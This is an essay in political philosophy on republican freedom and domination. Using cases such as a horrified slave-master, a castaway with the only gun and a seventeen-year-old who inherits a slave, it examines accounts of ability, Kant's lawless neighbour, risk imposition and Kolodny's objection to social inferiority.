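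Deterrence makes external checks harder to distinguish from internal ones. *Revising republican liberty* asks how a gentle giant with no interest in interfering differs from a criminal who holds back for fear of punishment. It argues that Pettit and Skinner can't both define unfreedom by a mere capacity to interfere and claim that deterrence promotes freedom, because a deterred criminal still has the capacity. Pettit can answer that the threat of prison replaces the criminal's option with a worse one, whereas the giant could take over the village without penalty. But the horrified master would suffer weeks of misery if he beat his slave. Republicans can rightly reply that this misery, unlike prison, would disappear if he stopped caring about the slave, but he may be unable to stop.

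### Two accounts of ability

According to the conditional account of ability, a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to. A woman reading at home beside an unlocked door can therefore leave, even though she has no wish to, while a prisoner can't leave her cell because she would fail if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds something like this idea in Hume and notes that it closely fits most of what we say about abilities.

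Kolodny has suggested, on the republicans' behalf but without endorsing it, a test for power that relies on the same idea. As Simpson describes it, we imagine that the master wants to interfere, keep everything else the same, including what everyone else wants, and ask whether he would succeed. Because the test assumes that he wants to interfere, the result doesn't depend on whether he is capable of wanting to. By this test, the horrified master has as much power as the other two.

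Keith Lehrer published a counterexample to the conditional account in 1968. In it, someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one he would take it, since there is nothing wrong with his arm. But he can't choose to, so he is "utterly unable" to touch one. Susan Wolf describes a woman attacked in a dark street who is too frightened even to consider screaming. She would scream if she chose to, but it seems wrong to say that she can.

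These examples support a stricter account, on which a person can do something only if she is also able to choose it. On this account, the horrified master lacks the power to beat his slave, and so does not dominate him in this respect.

Donald Davidson tried to rescue the conditional account by asking what a person would do if she had desires and beliefs that made the act reasonable, rather than if she chose or tried to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't help, because the man in Lehrer's example can't desire a red sweet. The horrified master likewise can't desire to beat anyone.

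Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes what people can do from what they can bring themselves to do. She thinks Wolf's victim can scream, since "she knows how to scream; she doesn't have laryngitis", but can't bring herself to. A republican could say the same of the horrified master, and add that a slave's freedom shouldn't depend on what his master can bring himself to do.

Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, answer that "bringing oneself" to act could mean two things. If it means acting on a deliberate decision, people can do many things without it. Someone who suddenly sees a cricket ball flying towards her may be able to catch it, though she would almost certainly miss if she stopped to deliberate. The frightened woman may likewise be able to scream spontaneously. But if it means making the kind of choice that every intentional act involves, it is hard to see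 how a person who can't make that choice could still be able to act.

A master who is horrified at the thought of beating his slave, and could never calmly decide to do it, may still lash out in a rage. He lacks the power to interfere only if he would also be incapable of it when angry, drunk or panicked.

A party that could never want to interfere may still have the ability to do so in a looser sense. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has a general ability to serve, though she can't serve now. But this isn't the sort of ability republicans need, because Pettit requires a dominating power to be "more or less ready to be exercised", and her ability to serve is not.

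### When the incapacity is love

Anyone with Lehrer's aversion would presumably be glad to lose it, but the horrified master may not want to lose his horror. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases where someone has the strength and skill to do something but can't bring himself to do it because of what he cares about. Such a person may even conclude that he ought to do it, then find when the moment comes that he can't.

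Frankfurt thought that some acts are unthinkable for any sane person. Nobody sane could choose to destroy the world to save his finger from a scratch, and anyone who had to weigh it up before refusing would already have something wrong with him. People can't drop such limits at will, but the limits don't frustrate them, because they come from what people can't help caring about.

A republican could use this to narrow Pettit's exception for phobias. A phobia may stop someone from doing what he wants, but a master who can't beat his slave because he loves him is doing exactly what he wants. His restraint looks like the firmest kind of goodwill, and republicans have always said that goodwill makes no difference.

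But drawing the line there has an odd result. Suppose a neurotic terror of violence keeps a master from beating his slave. A doctor then cures the terror, but the master is left with a love that he is equally incapable of acting against. He would begin to dominate the slave on the day of the cure, even though he could never have chosen to beat him, before or after it.

Pettit's writings don't settle which account of ability republicans should adopt. Pettit says that another agent dominates you if he could interfere should he want to, which suggests the conditional account. Yet Lovett and Pettit say that a benevolent person dominates by having an "unimpaired, unhindered ability to interfere", and an inability to choose the act looks like an impairment.

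Pettit's requirement that dominators know about their power also fits the conditional account badly. The master in Spain who forgot he owned a slave would still be obeyed if he gave the slave an order, but Pettit doesn't count him as dominating the slave. If ignorance can take away the power by keeping the choice from arising, it seems that an inability to will the act could take it away too. Pettit could reply that he objects to depending on what other people want, not on what they know, so he varies the master's wishes but not the master's beliefs. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why we should consider wishes the master cannot have.

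The stricter account is also awkward for republicans because they have to decide how firm a motive must be before it counts as an incapacity. Southwood and Gilabert don't define incapacity, but they mention the possibility that being incapable of a choice just means being robustly disposed not to make it. In that case, the principled master may be nearly incapable of beating his slave after forty years, and his domination would lessen as his kindness became more fixed. Republicans would then have lost the example they started from. To keep it, they need to say that a disposition, however reliable, is never an inability. The principled master could choose to beat his slave and never does, while the horrified master could not, and this may be a real difference even if they have behaved identically.

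Republicans would also have to apply the stricter account to slaves, including any whose upbringing has left them unable even to consider leaving. Such a slave would be like the one who can't swim the Tiber, and Pettit would have to say that his master doesn't make him unfree to leave. Republicans can answer that whoever brought the slave up interfered with him by taking that option away. That answer covers most real cases, since slaves seldom acquire such incapacities by accident.

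### Four restraints on a man with a gun

The castaway with the only gun is a good test case because no legal system complicates it. There are several possible reasons why he has never threatened his companion.

Suppose the man with the gun is gentle, but his character could still change. He has the power to interfere on either account of ability, since he could choose to use the gun and would succeed if he did. A long record of gentleness makes interference less likely but does not remove his power to interfere. Simpson, who is willing to rely on internal restraints, would normally judge them by something like how well the powerful person responds to the right reasons. But the man with the gun would decide which reasons were right. If his companion wanted to swim through shark-infested water to a passing ship, a man who responded to reasons might well stop her at gunpoint for her own good.

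Suppose instead that he promises never to use the rifle on her but reserves the right to take the promise back whenever he likes. He still has the power to shoot her. Even if he gave up that right, he could break his word, and nobody on the island would punish him. A promise changes what he is permitted to do more than what he is able to do. If he wanted to give up the power, he would do better to hand her the rifle's bolt. If she hid it well, he could not fire without her agreement, whether or not he kept his word.

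Now suppose that he can't bring himself to interfere with her, and that nobody can change this. On the conditional account he still has the power to interfere, since he would succeed if he chose to. On the stricter account nobody has that power, even though the gun is still there.

A point Randolph Clarke makes about abilities, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the stricter account. Suppose something would prevent a person from acting if he tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to him. Clarke says that even if this person has the capacity to act, it isn't up to him whether he exercises it. Clarke was discussing obstacles to a person who tries, but an obstacle that keeps him from ever trying seems to leave even less up to him. The castaway may be physically able to pull a trigger, but it isn't up to him whether he ever threatens his companion.

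His incapacity has to be very broad, though. A man who can't point a gun at anyone may still be able to interfere by lying. He might tell his companion that the far side of the island is full of snakes, because he worries she will fall off the cliffs there. If he can do that with impunity, he still dominates her in her choice of where to walk.

In the last version, a doctor has also survived the wreck, and the man can't want to interfere only because she drugs his water every morning. Philosophers who study dispositions discuss a crystal glass that would turn into steel if someone were about to strike it. The glass still seems fragile, even though striking it would never break it. Likewise, the man may still have a violent temper, even though the doctor always calms him in time. On the conditional account, he keeps his power to interfere because he would succeed if he somehow chose to. On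 the stricter account, he has no such power while the drug works.

But the doctor can stop giving him the drug. She could tell his companion to do all the cooking or face an armed man in his natural state. A credible threat is itself interference, so the doctor has power over the companion whether or not she ever makes the threat. On the stricter account, the drug has freed the companion from the man only to put her in the doctor's power. (The doctor also dominates the man, and interferes with him every morning.)

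Whether the companion is any freer depends on who controls the doctor. According to Lovett and Pettit, some republicans think that the exposed person must control the power herself, at least indirectly, while others would accept control by people who make common cause with her, or by well-designed laws. If the companion must have control herself, the doctor's vigilance helps only if the companion can direct it. If an ally's control is enough, the doctor may be a suitable check on the man, but somebody still has to check the doctor. If, however, the doctor treated the man once, with permanent effect, and can do nothing more to him, then she has no power over the companion through him, and again nobody can alter his motive.

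### Having no say and having no master

Republicans can object that even when nobody can alter the man's motive, his companion has no say. She had no part in making him incapable of interfering, and could do nothing if he recovered. His preferences never change, but nothing would protect her if they did, and Pettit doesn't want anyone's freedom to depend on another person's preferences.

The best reply is that there is no decision for the companion to have a say in. People need a check on power because its holder could decide to use it against them, and here nobody can make that decision. Pettit objects to people having to live by someone else's permission, but a man who couldn't refuse permission isn't giving it. The companion has no say over the tides either, and republicans don't think the tides make her unfree.

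This reply seems right if the incapacity is complete and permanent. If it might wear off, the companion is like someone whose neighbours might form a gang, and how much she should worry depends on how likely that is. Republicans objected to kind masters because such masters could still turn against the people under them, but to call the companion unfree already, a republican would have to say that she is subject to a will that can't turn against her.

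Republicans who accept the reply must also accept an uncomfortable result: the companion of a man who could never want to interfere is free, while the slave of a merely devoted master is not, even though both may be equally safe and neither may be able to tell which sort of man they are dealing with. Pettit's idea that we treat other people as agents with open options at least explains the difference, because interfering is an open option only for the devoted master. It won't persuade critics who think that only the risk matters. But the exception makes very little difference to republicans where human masters are concerned, since drink, grief, fear or argument could bring almost anyone, if not everyone, to interfere with someone.

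## Who is wronged, and by whom, if nothing is done?

Livia is seventeen when her uncle dies and leaves her a slave called Felix. She never asked for him, and she can't free him because the law, much like a rule in Roman law, forbids anyone under twenty to free a slave. She has never given him an order. But the law lets her beat him, and like most people, she could bring herself to do it. By Pettit's definition, Livia dominates Felix, so he is unfree, but it is much less clear that she has wronged him.

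Saying that Livia has wronged Felix means more than that slavery is wrong or that Felix is badly off. It means that she has breached a duty she owes to him in particular. Such breaches usually change what people can demand of each other. If a lodger reads his landlady's letters, she can resent it, while her neighbours can only disapprove. She can insist on an apology or forgive him, and if she had told him he could read them, there would have been no breach. Livia's case doesn't fit this pattern easily. She might say she is sorry that she owns Felix, but people can say that to express sorrow without admitting they wronged anyone.

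Livia can't have a duty to give up her power now if she is unable to. The same goes for the gentle giant, who can't make himself smaller. For some people, giving up the power would be worse than keeping it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit accepts that in a state of nature, where there is no law, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. A mother alone on an island with her baby could end this domination only by abandoning the child. If merely having such power wronged the baby, she couldn't avoid wronging it.

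### Domination as something people do

The simplest explanation of Livia's innocence is that she hasn't done anything. Some theorists go further and hold that domination is something people do, so she doesn't even dominate Felix. Marilyn Friedman proposes that people dominate others only through "actual or attempted arbitrary interference". Eva Kittay holds that a carer dominates a dependent person only if she abuses her power over them. Both have ordinary care in mind. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, but if she would never consider it, it seems unreasonable to regard her as her patient's master.

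An example that the encyclopedia takes from Katz supports the same conclusion. Suppose Columbus had sailed around the edges of the Americas without landing, and had never used his power to exploit and destroy the societies there. The people on shore might have seen only a sail. It would be odd to call this European domination, and odder still to say that he had wronged those people.

Victoria Costa makes the best objection to these theorists. If domination requires interference, she says, then women who avoid interference by "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance" are not dominated. A wife might spend twenty years learning to keep a bad-tempered husband calm, and become so good at it that he never lays a hand on her. Theorists who conclude that he doesn't dominate her wrongly credit his restraint for what her skill has achieved.

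Costa is right about the wife, but her husband has probably done a good deal, by letting her see his temper and enjoying the results. Thomas Wartenberg argues that past uses of power can shape a relationship long afterwards, and the encyclopedia extends this to power used on other people. A worker who has seen her boss dismiss colleagues at will does whatever he tells her, though he has never threatened her. She has a complaint about his behavior, and Friedman could accommodate it by counting the dismissals as an exercise of power over her too. Felix's case differs from both because he doesn't have to placate Livia and she has never made an example of anyone.

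Costa's objection therefore shows that people can dominate without interfering, but not that they wrong anyone merely by dominating. The first claim can be true without the second if domination isn't an action. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that domination is a position of power, which people hold whether they welcome or resent its privileges. If so, Friedman may be wrong about what domination is but nearly right about when a dominator does wrong.

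She would have to allow for one wrong that isn't interference. Melvin Rogers points out that Black American writers such as David Walker and Maria W. Stewart wanted white Americans to give up their contempt as well as their power. A master who never touches his slave but thinks of him as a lesser creature may wrong him by treating him with contempt. But this complaint is about the master's attitude, and Livia has no such attitude towards Felix.

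### Kant's lawless neighbour

In three years Livia will be able to free Felix. If she then puts it off because she has got used to owning him, he will have a much better complaint against her, even if she still never gives him an order. She will be keeping a power she could give up. Similarly, the castaway with the only gun could hand his companion the rifle's bolt, and perhaps he wrongs her if he doesn't.

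Immanuel Kant gives an argument of this kind in a note to *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, in a 2012 translation). People commonly assume, he says, that I may not treat someone as an enemy unless he has already harmed me. Kant agrees if we both live under the same law, because an authority over both of us then gives each of us security. But a neighbour in a state of nature takes this security away, and "simply by living in this state inflicts harm on me". He need not have attacked me. His condition is lawless, which makes him a constant threat, so I can require him either to enter a legal order with me or to move away. (Kant's verb is *lädieren*. Some translators use "wrongs" instead of "inflicts harm on", which fits better, since the neighbour may not have made me any worse off.)

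Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, takes Kant's words "constant threat" to refer to a lack of assurance between neighbours, not to how likely one is to attack. Suppose two farmers agree about who owns which field, but there is no court or police force. If one keeps off the other's field without any assurance that she will keep off his, he lets her treat his field as available for her purposes. Ripstein says that nobody can have an enforceable duty to accept such one-sided terms. She has no such duty either, so neither can rightfully make the other keep out until a public authority binds them both.

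This argument doesn't depend on the farmers being greedy. Kant says it holds "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". The neighbour may be so kind that the field is perfectly safe, but Ripstein argues that the farmer has no duty to assume so. This is close to the republican view that goodwill is not enough, but goes further by giving each farmer something to demand of the other.

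According to Ripstein, however, the argument covers only rights that people acquire, such as property and contracts. A person has a right to defend his own body even where there is no state, so his neighbour's duty not to hit him doesn't depend on a court. If the giant wrongs the villagers by staying outside the law, the argument can explain that wrong only where their fields are concerned. It doesn't explain how he wrongs them by having the power to pick them up and throw them in the river, which they would surely mind more.

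It is also unclear whether the wrong is done to anyone in particular. Ripstein quotes Kant's remark that people who feud in a state of nature "do each other no wrong", though they "do wrong in the highest degree by willing to be and to remain" in it. That sounds like a wrong with no particular victim. But in the note on the lawless neighbour, I am the one who can require him to join or leave, which sounds like a claim I have against him. The two passages are consistent if raiding someone's field breaches no duty to its owner but refusing to set up a court with him breaches one.

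If this is right, the wrong is refusing to leave the lawless condition, and the duty to leave it is mutual. Andreas Schmidt imagines two evenly matched gunslingers who could each kill the other at any moment, and says that each dominates the other. On Kant's view, neither would have a stronger complaint than the other until one proposed a common law and the other rejected it.

The giant could agree to the village's laws and appear when its court summoned him, but the court couldn't make him obey. Kant doesn't think that being so much more powerful would excuse the giant from trying. In another note, Kant imagines a "great Aeon", the most exalted being in the world apart from God. He sees no reason why the Aeon should have only the right to command, and Kant himself only the duty to obey, if each does the duties of his position. He makes an exception for God because he thinks the idea of duty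 doesn't apply to God. So the giant may owe the villagers whatever submission he can manage. Once he has done everything he can to accept their law, he can only move away, and he will have neighbours wherever he goes.

The castaway has no such excuse if his companion asks for the rifle's bolt. His refusal may show that he has some use for the rifle in mind, in which case her complaint is partly about what he might do. But even if they both know that he will never threaten her, and he refuses only because he likes having a working rifle, he still seems to treat her badly. She minds living at his mercy, and he could end that by giving up very little.

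But refusing a reasonable request can wrong someone even over something as small as a dripping tap. If this is why the castaway wrongs his companion, the wrong depends on her minding and on how little the bolt matters to him. Republicans want to say that her position is objectionable whether she minds or not. They could reply that her freedom is worth far more than a quiet night, so he needs a far better reason for refusing. But that makes the wrong serious only if they have already shown that his power takes away a freedom that valuable even though he will never interfere.

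Ripstein's account of freedom is a quicker way to show that Felix is wronged. Valentini explains in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* that on this account a person is independent if "nobody gets to tell you what purposes to pursue with your means". If Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers, John is worse off but just as independent. The slave of a generous master isn't independent, because his decisions always need his master's authorisation. Everyone has a right to independence, so a person who lacks it in this way is wronged as well as unfree.

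Valentini objects that this is circular. We can't tell whether other people are interfering with someone's means until we know which means are his by right. Ripstein wanted to derive people's rights from their freedom, but his definition of freedom already assumes those rights. It also seems to imply that someone the state rightly imprisons has lost no freedom. The circularity may matter little in Felix's case, because hardly anyone now doubts that he has a right not to be someone's property. But it leaves us without an argument about the giant. The villagers are wronged if they have a right not to live near anyone so strong, and we still need to establish whether they have that right.

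### The people who made her a master

Felix has other people to blame besides Livia. Her uncle could have freed him in his will but chose to leave him to her. The legislators could have abolished slavery. If Felix runs away, an innkeeper will report him and a magistrate will send him back. Livia could hardly be anyone's master without their help.

Gädeke thinks that all domination between human beings depends in this way on other people, whom she calls peripheral agents, following Wartenberg. In one of her examples, a society treats sexual harassment as a kind of flirting, and regards a woman who complains as playing the game. Any man's power over a woman then depends on everyone who would shrug if she told them what he had done. Gädeke argues that nobody can hold lasting power over others unless people at least tacitly allow it. Even when a kidnapper keeps someone locked up for years, we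 should ask why none of the neighbours noticed. She sets aside a deity or an alien so powerful that it needs nobody's help, and the giant seems to belong with them.

Some of these people are more to blame than others. The encyclopedia mentions Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays the regime's slogans in his shop window. This extends the regime's power a little, but if he took the slogans down, the regime would punish him and carry on much as before. The innkeeper who reports runaways is often in a similar position. A legislature that could abolish slavery with one vote has no such excuse, and neither does the uncle, who could have freed Felix and given up very little.

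A critic of republicanism can explain the legislators' wrong by probable interference, without conceding that unexercised power itself wrongs anyone. The legislators were writing a law for thousands of owners and couldn't know which of them would be cruel. Even if they had known that Livia was harmless, they couldn't have known who would own Felix after her. They exposed a great many people, including Felix, to a serious danger.

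To exclude this explanation, suppose the uncle knew that neither Livia nor any later owner would ever interfere with Felix. He still seems to have wronged Felix by not freeing him, which somewhat supports the republicans. But some of that impression may again come from the legal restrictions that no owner can lift. If we imagine Felix without those restrictions, so that his slavery consists only in a power that nobody will ever use, we can be much less confident that the uncle's will gravely wronged him. It may have been thoughtless, like leaving someone's name on a list of debtors after he has paid.

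Nobody created the giant's power. The villagers could perhaps blame a government that could have protected them but didn't. But if no government could have restrained him, they have nobody to accuse.

### Complaints with nobody to blame

Perhaps the villagers don't need anyone to accuse, since Pettit allows complaints that are addressed to someone even though no one has committed an offense. Felix could ask the assembly for a different law, whereas someone who has been wronged might ask for an apology.

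Nineteenth-century labour republicans made complaints of this sort. A writer in the *Journal of United Labor* said that because a privileged few owned the land and tools, a worker could not produce anything "without giving himself a boss, or master". A woman who is still looking for work has no boss, so no boss dominates her. Even if every employer she might choose is decent and knows no way to run a business except by hiring people, she can still object to a system that makes her choose one of them.

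Republicans disagree about whether the system itself dominates her. Pettit and Lovett say that only agents dominate, and that laws and customs only help them do it. Gädeke thinks that people can also suffer systemic domination, even when no particular person has power over them. In Gädeke's example, a woman in a sexist society might live and work only with other women, yet everyone else's habits and assumptions would still limit her standing. Gädeke also has a practical reason for not concentrating on wrongdoers. If we treat domination as the misbehaviour of a few individuals, we may think that punishing them is enough and leave the norms that gave them power in place.

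This seems the best description of Felix's complaint if the uncle and the legislators are dead and Livia is the only person involved who is still alive. But the complaint may not lack a wrongdoer for long. Once Felix has put his case to people who could change the law without undue burden, they wrong him if they ignore it, because they are then choosing to leave Livia's power in place, even though they did not create it. Livia may also wrong him if they ask her opinion and she says nothing.

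The villagers' complaint about the giant is different, because there may never be anyone who can act on it. If the giant has done all he can and nobody else can help, the villagers can demand no more of anyone than if they lived under a volcano. A republican can still call them unfree, but it is hard to say, on Pettit's own account of complaints, who their complaint would be addressed to.

### The speeding driver and the sleeping man

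Philosophers of risk discuss cases in which it seems possible to wrong someone even though nothing happens to them. A driver races through a village at night and misses a man asleep on the verge by half a metre. The man sleeps on and never finds out. Most people would say the driver did something wrong, but it is less obvious that he harmed the sleeping man, or wronged him in particular.

Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, argues that a risk like this is not a harm. He imagines three women whose lives go equally well until they are thirty, when each has a heart scan. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up her results and tells her that she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. They then live outwardly identical lives until all three die in a car accident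 at forty. (Ava and Bao had less than a 3 per cent chance of getting that far.)

Anyone choosing between these lives at thirty would have good reason to choose Carol's. But Herington thinks that, in hindsight, Bao's life went as well as Carol's, and that Ava's went worse only because she knew about the danger.

Claire Finkelstein disagrees, arguing that people want to be secure and that a risk frustrates this desire even if they never learn about it. Herington doubts that we would still want security if we knew whether we would keep the things we wanted to secure. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that a risk is itself a loss, perhaps of autonomy, from the claim that it has harmful consequences. Only the first could apply to the sleeping man, since the car had no effect on him. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* argues that three recent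 defenses of this kind of claim fail, whether we understand risk subjectively or objectively.

But the driver may have wronged the man without harming him. Herington himself finds it plausible that imposing a risk on someone wrongs them by disrespecting their status as an equal, which is why he uses a disease as his example. Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that deliberately imposing a risk on someone without their consent can be both a wrong and a harm, and that it is a wrong when, on balance, one ought not to do it. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, if risking is wrong in itself, it can't matter that no injury followed. That seems right, since the driver behaved the same way whether the man was half a metre from the car or in front of it.

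*Imposing Risks* argues that putting someone at higher risk can create a defective relation between two people, such as domination in Pettit's republican sense. On this view, the sleeping man could complain that the driver took it upon himself to gamble with the sleeper's life.

Everyone imposes risks on others. A careful driver on her way to the shops has some chance of killing each person she passes. If every risk were a wrong, she would wrong dozens of people on a single trip. The right must therefore be against unreasonable risks, and whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on how large it is.

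It is also hard to say what the driver owes the man. David McCarthy suggests understanding liability as a response to imposing risks, and Handfield and Pisciotta defend him against the charge that this doesn't fit the law of negligence. But if the man found out about the car the next morning, we would expect the police to fine the driver, not the driver to compensate him. The fine suggests that speeding is an offence against the public, but leaves open whether the man also has a complaint of his own.

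Even if he does, Felix's case is different, because the driver did something dangerous and Livia merely has a power. A healthy carrier of typhoid is more like her. The carrier never sought the infection, can't get rid of it, and may never have passed it on. She doesn't wrong her neighbours by carrying it, but she would if she took a job as a cook. Livia must also take precautions. If she knows that wine makes her violent, she should avoid it when Felix is in the house. How much care each of them must take depends on the danger, so the carrier could work as a cook if her infection turned out to be one that almost never spreads.

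The comparison does not help republicans when interference is very unlikely, which is where they most need it. A man sleeping beside the road has a strong complaint if a driver takes a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing him, but hardly any if she slows down until the chance is one in a hundred million. Pettit denies that the concern about being under someone's power shrinks in this way. So the driver case can help to show that we may wrong people without affecting them, but the wrong shrinks as interference becomes less likely. If Livia wrongs Felix when there is almost no chance that she will ever interfere with him, it must be for some other reason.

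A different understanding of risk might narrow this gap. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be, meaning roughly how much explanation it would need. Suppose a man sets up a gun that will fire at his neighbour if a machine draws one particular ticket out of a hundred million. The neighbour seems to have a serious complaint against the man, but would have hardly any against a careful driver who was equally unlikely to kill him. Something would have to go wrong for the driver to kill him, such as her brakes failing, whereas the machine could draw that ticket as easily as any other.

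A republican could say that the powerful are like the man's machine, because they need only decide to interfere and nothing has to break first. This is plausible for a master who has so far not felt like beating anyone, but much less so for the giant, who loathes company. If he came down from his cave to rule the village, everyone would ask what had happened to him.

Felix may come to be as sure that Livia won't interfere with him as he is that no car will hit him in his own bed. He could still mind that she owns him, but he would find it hard to say what she was exposing him to. He might do better to say that he objects to being her inferior.

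## Is the complaint about inferiority rather than freedom?

Felix could object to being Livia's inferior even if he didn't think of himself as unfree. A footman can leave his job whenever he likes and still hate having to stand behind his employer's chair. Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have been trying to express this kind of complaint and have mistaken it for one about freedom.

In *The Pecking Order*, a short summary of his book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) argues that there is a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He considers familiar convictions one at a time, such as that officials should not be corrupt or that discrimination is wrong. For each, he argues that natural rights and the fair distribution of goods don't fully explain it, and suggests an objection to inferiority as the explanation. He doesn't rest his case on any one conviction,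 and asks doubtful readers to work through several before deciding.

### What makes someone an inferior

Kolodny thinks people can be inferior in power, authority or regard. Livia has power *over* Felix, but people can also have more power *in comparison with* someone, meaning more power over third parties. Kolodny imagines a society without taxis in which many drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but, because of prejudice, nobody gives lifts to black hitchhikers. He doesn't think refusing someone a lift interferes with their choices. But white people can get drivers to help them and black people can't, so white people have more power in comparison with black people.

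Authority, in Kolodny's sense, is power that one person routinely uses to give orders and that another routinely obeys. Regard includes the respect, courtesy and willingness to help that people get from others. Kolodny objects to unmerited differences in regard. We may admire a runner for her speed, but shopkeepers who always serve her first because of her family rank her above the other customers.

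A difference in regard need not give anyone more power. Suppose the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, but both punishments deter attackers equally well. Kolodny says this law gives white people no additional power but still makes an objectionable distinction in status.

His extreme examples are bondage and caste. A slave has a particular superior, while someone in a low caste may have none but is beneath each member of the higher castes. Felix's position resembles both. He is beneath Livia and also beneath every free person in town, since they can marry and own property and he can't. Livia can change that only by freeing him. This helps explain why his position seems so bad even though she has never given him an order.

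Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks why we should think power and regard belong together, and which human interest the objection to inferiority protects. Kolodny bases people's claims to have their lives improved on interests such as a flourishing life, but according to Sharp he identifies no comparable interest behind the objection to inferiority. Sharp is right that this is a gap. But republicans also have to take some claim as basic, and the claim that nobody should be in another person's power is no more obvious than the claim that nobody should be another person's inferior.

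### When a difference in power doesn't matter

Almost everyone deals with people who have more power than they do, and usually this is harmless. Kolodny explains this by "tempering factors", which make a difference in power, authority or regard less objectionable or unobjectionable. Icardi gives the everyday examples of flight attendants, who can order passengers about only on the plane, and teachers, who can tell students what to do only within limits. It also helps if the difference arises by chance in a single encounter, or if the weaker party can easily leave.

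A deeper equality between the parties can also temper a difference in power. Wilson (2024), in a review of the book also titled *The Pecking Order*, describes this as standing as equals in some other recognised relationship. For instance, a foreman and a bricklayer might have equal votes in the same union.

None of these factors helps Felix. Livia's power over him lasts until she frees him, sells him or dies, and it covers nearly everything he does. If he runs away, a magistrate will send him back. She might play dice with him every evening as though they were equals, but their society recognises only her ownership of him.

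Kolodny needs further factors for the state, because its power is permanent and hard to escape. He describes the state as "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and asks how citizens can avoid being inferior to those people. He proposes, among other things, that officials should have no more discretion than their work requires and that citizens should have equal opportunities to influence them. Sharp points out that choosing the next master with a million fellow bondsmen would do little to make anyone less of a bondsman. This shows that an equal say in who holds power isn't enough if that power is unlimited, though Sharp doesn't think it refutes Kolodny, who relies on several factors at once.

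### Using power, welcoming it and submitting to it

Even without any tempering factors, Kolodny doesn't think that greater power is enough to make someone a superior. If it were, as Valliere explains in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, we would be inferior to every stronger person who walked past us in the street. Kolodny says that at least one of three further conditions must hold:

- The stronger party exercises the power.
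- The stronger party endorses having it, for example by welcoming it, accepting gifts meant to placate him, or wanting other people to look up to him because of it.
- The weaker party submits, for example by fearing the power, feeling grateful that the other person doesn't use it, or pretending to feel either.

Pettit concludes from these conditions that subordination is "essentially subjective", adding that the weaker party "presumably" notices when the stronger exercises or endorses the power. He also thinks that either party could end the subordination without any change in the law, the stronger by refusing to use or endorse the power and the weaker by responding with indifference or defiance. If this were right, Nora in *A Doll's House* would no longer be subordinate once her husband Torvald was full of goodwill and regretted his legal power over her, and people who failed to overcome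 their submissive attitudes would be solely to blame for their subordination.

Pettit thinks Kolodny gives people a much weaker reason to change the law than republicans do. Laws protect people from domination just by existing, as antibodies protect them from a disease, whether or not anyone notices. But laws might not remove the beliefs and feelings that go with hierarchy, and people might remove them without any law.

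Kolodny's text doesn't fully support this reading. The word "presumably" is Pettit's, and the list of ways to endorse a power, which Pettit quotes from Kolodny, doesn't require the weaker party to notice anything. Valliere reports a passage in which Kolodny considers someone who exercises power over others without anybody knowing it, including the person with the power. Kolodny calls this an "exotic possibility", but thinks the relationship could still be objectionable. If the weaker people found out, they might well complain about what had been going on before they knew.

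Han van Wietmarschen thinks that one social position is above another when people are expected to value its occupants more. Kolodny replies that people who discovered the hidden power would be complaining about the power, since nobody had ranked them lower. His reply is hard to reconcile with the view that subordination always depends on what the weaker party thinks or feels.

Pettit is also wrong that either party can end subordination alone. He accepts that any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, so it ends only when all three are absent. A slave who defies a brutal master is still beneath him, and we can't say that this is only the slave's own fault. Nor does a master's regret about his power end the subordination of a slave who trembles when he enters the room.

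Torvald's regret doesn't solve Nora's problem either. Her society gives men powers that it denies to women, so other men have more power than she does, whatever Torvald feels. Her society may also show her less regard. Pettit redescribes regard as "status power" and applies the same conditions to it. But on Valliere's reading, Kolodny applies them only to power and authority, and the example of unequal punishments suggests that people can be inferior in regard without any difference in power. Kolodny therefore has a stronger case for changing the marriage laws than Pettit allows, though it is a case about the position of women and not only about Torvald.

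Pettit is right that only natural persons can be superiors on Kolodny's view. Kolodny confirmed in 2025 that "only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other". So on this view a company can't be superior to its employees. But according to Valliere, an endnote in Kolodny's book adds that someone may be inferior to each member of a collective, or to the people who control an artificial agent. Pettit recognises this for the state, whose officials can subordinate citizens even though the state itself can't.

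### A giant who enjoys being a giant

For Pettit, a power to interfere that nobody uses, mentions or fears is still domination, while on the probability view it hardly matters. On Kolodny's view, whether it makes anyone an inferior depends partly on what its holder thinks about having it.

The gentle giant doesn't use his power over the village and takes no pleasure in it, and the villagers don't fear him, so Icardi says Kolodny wouldn't count them as his inferiors. (She says Kolodny counts only exercised power, but that description is too narrow, since for him endorsing a power can be enough.) Kolodny also requires a genuine relationship, in which the parties deal with each other or belong to a common society, and a giant who hides in a cave may not meet even that condition. This requirement also makes the general with the missiles an easy case for Kolodny. Gaus was in some danger, but he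 was not the general's inferior, because he had no dealings with the general and belonged to a different society.

Suppose, however, that the giant belongs to the village and likes to lie in his cave thinking about how he could rule it tomorrow. He never tells anyone and would never do it. If we take Kolodny's list literally, the giant endorses his power, so the villagers are his inferiors without knowing it. It is odd that their position could depend on a private daydream. The objection may be to the giant's attitude, like a master's contempt for his slave, more than to any position the villagers are in.

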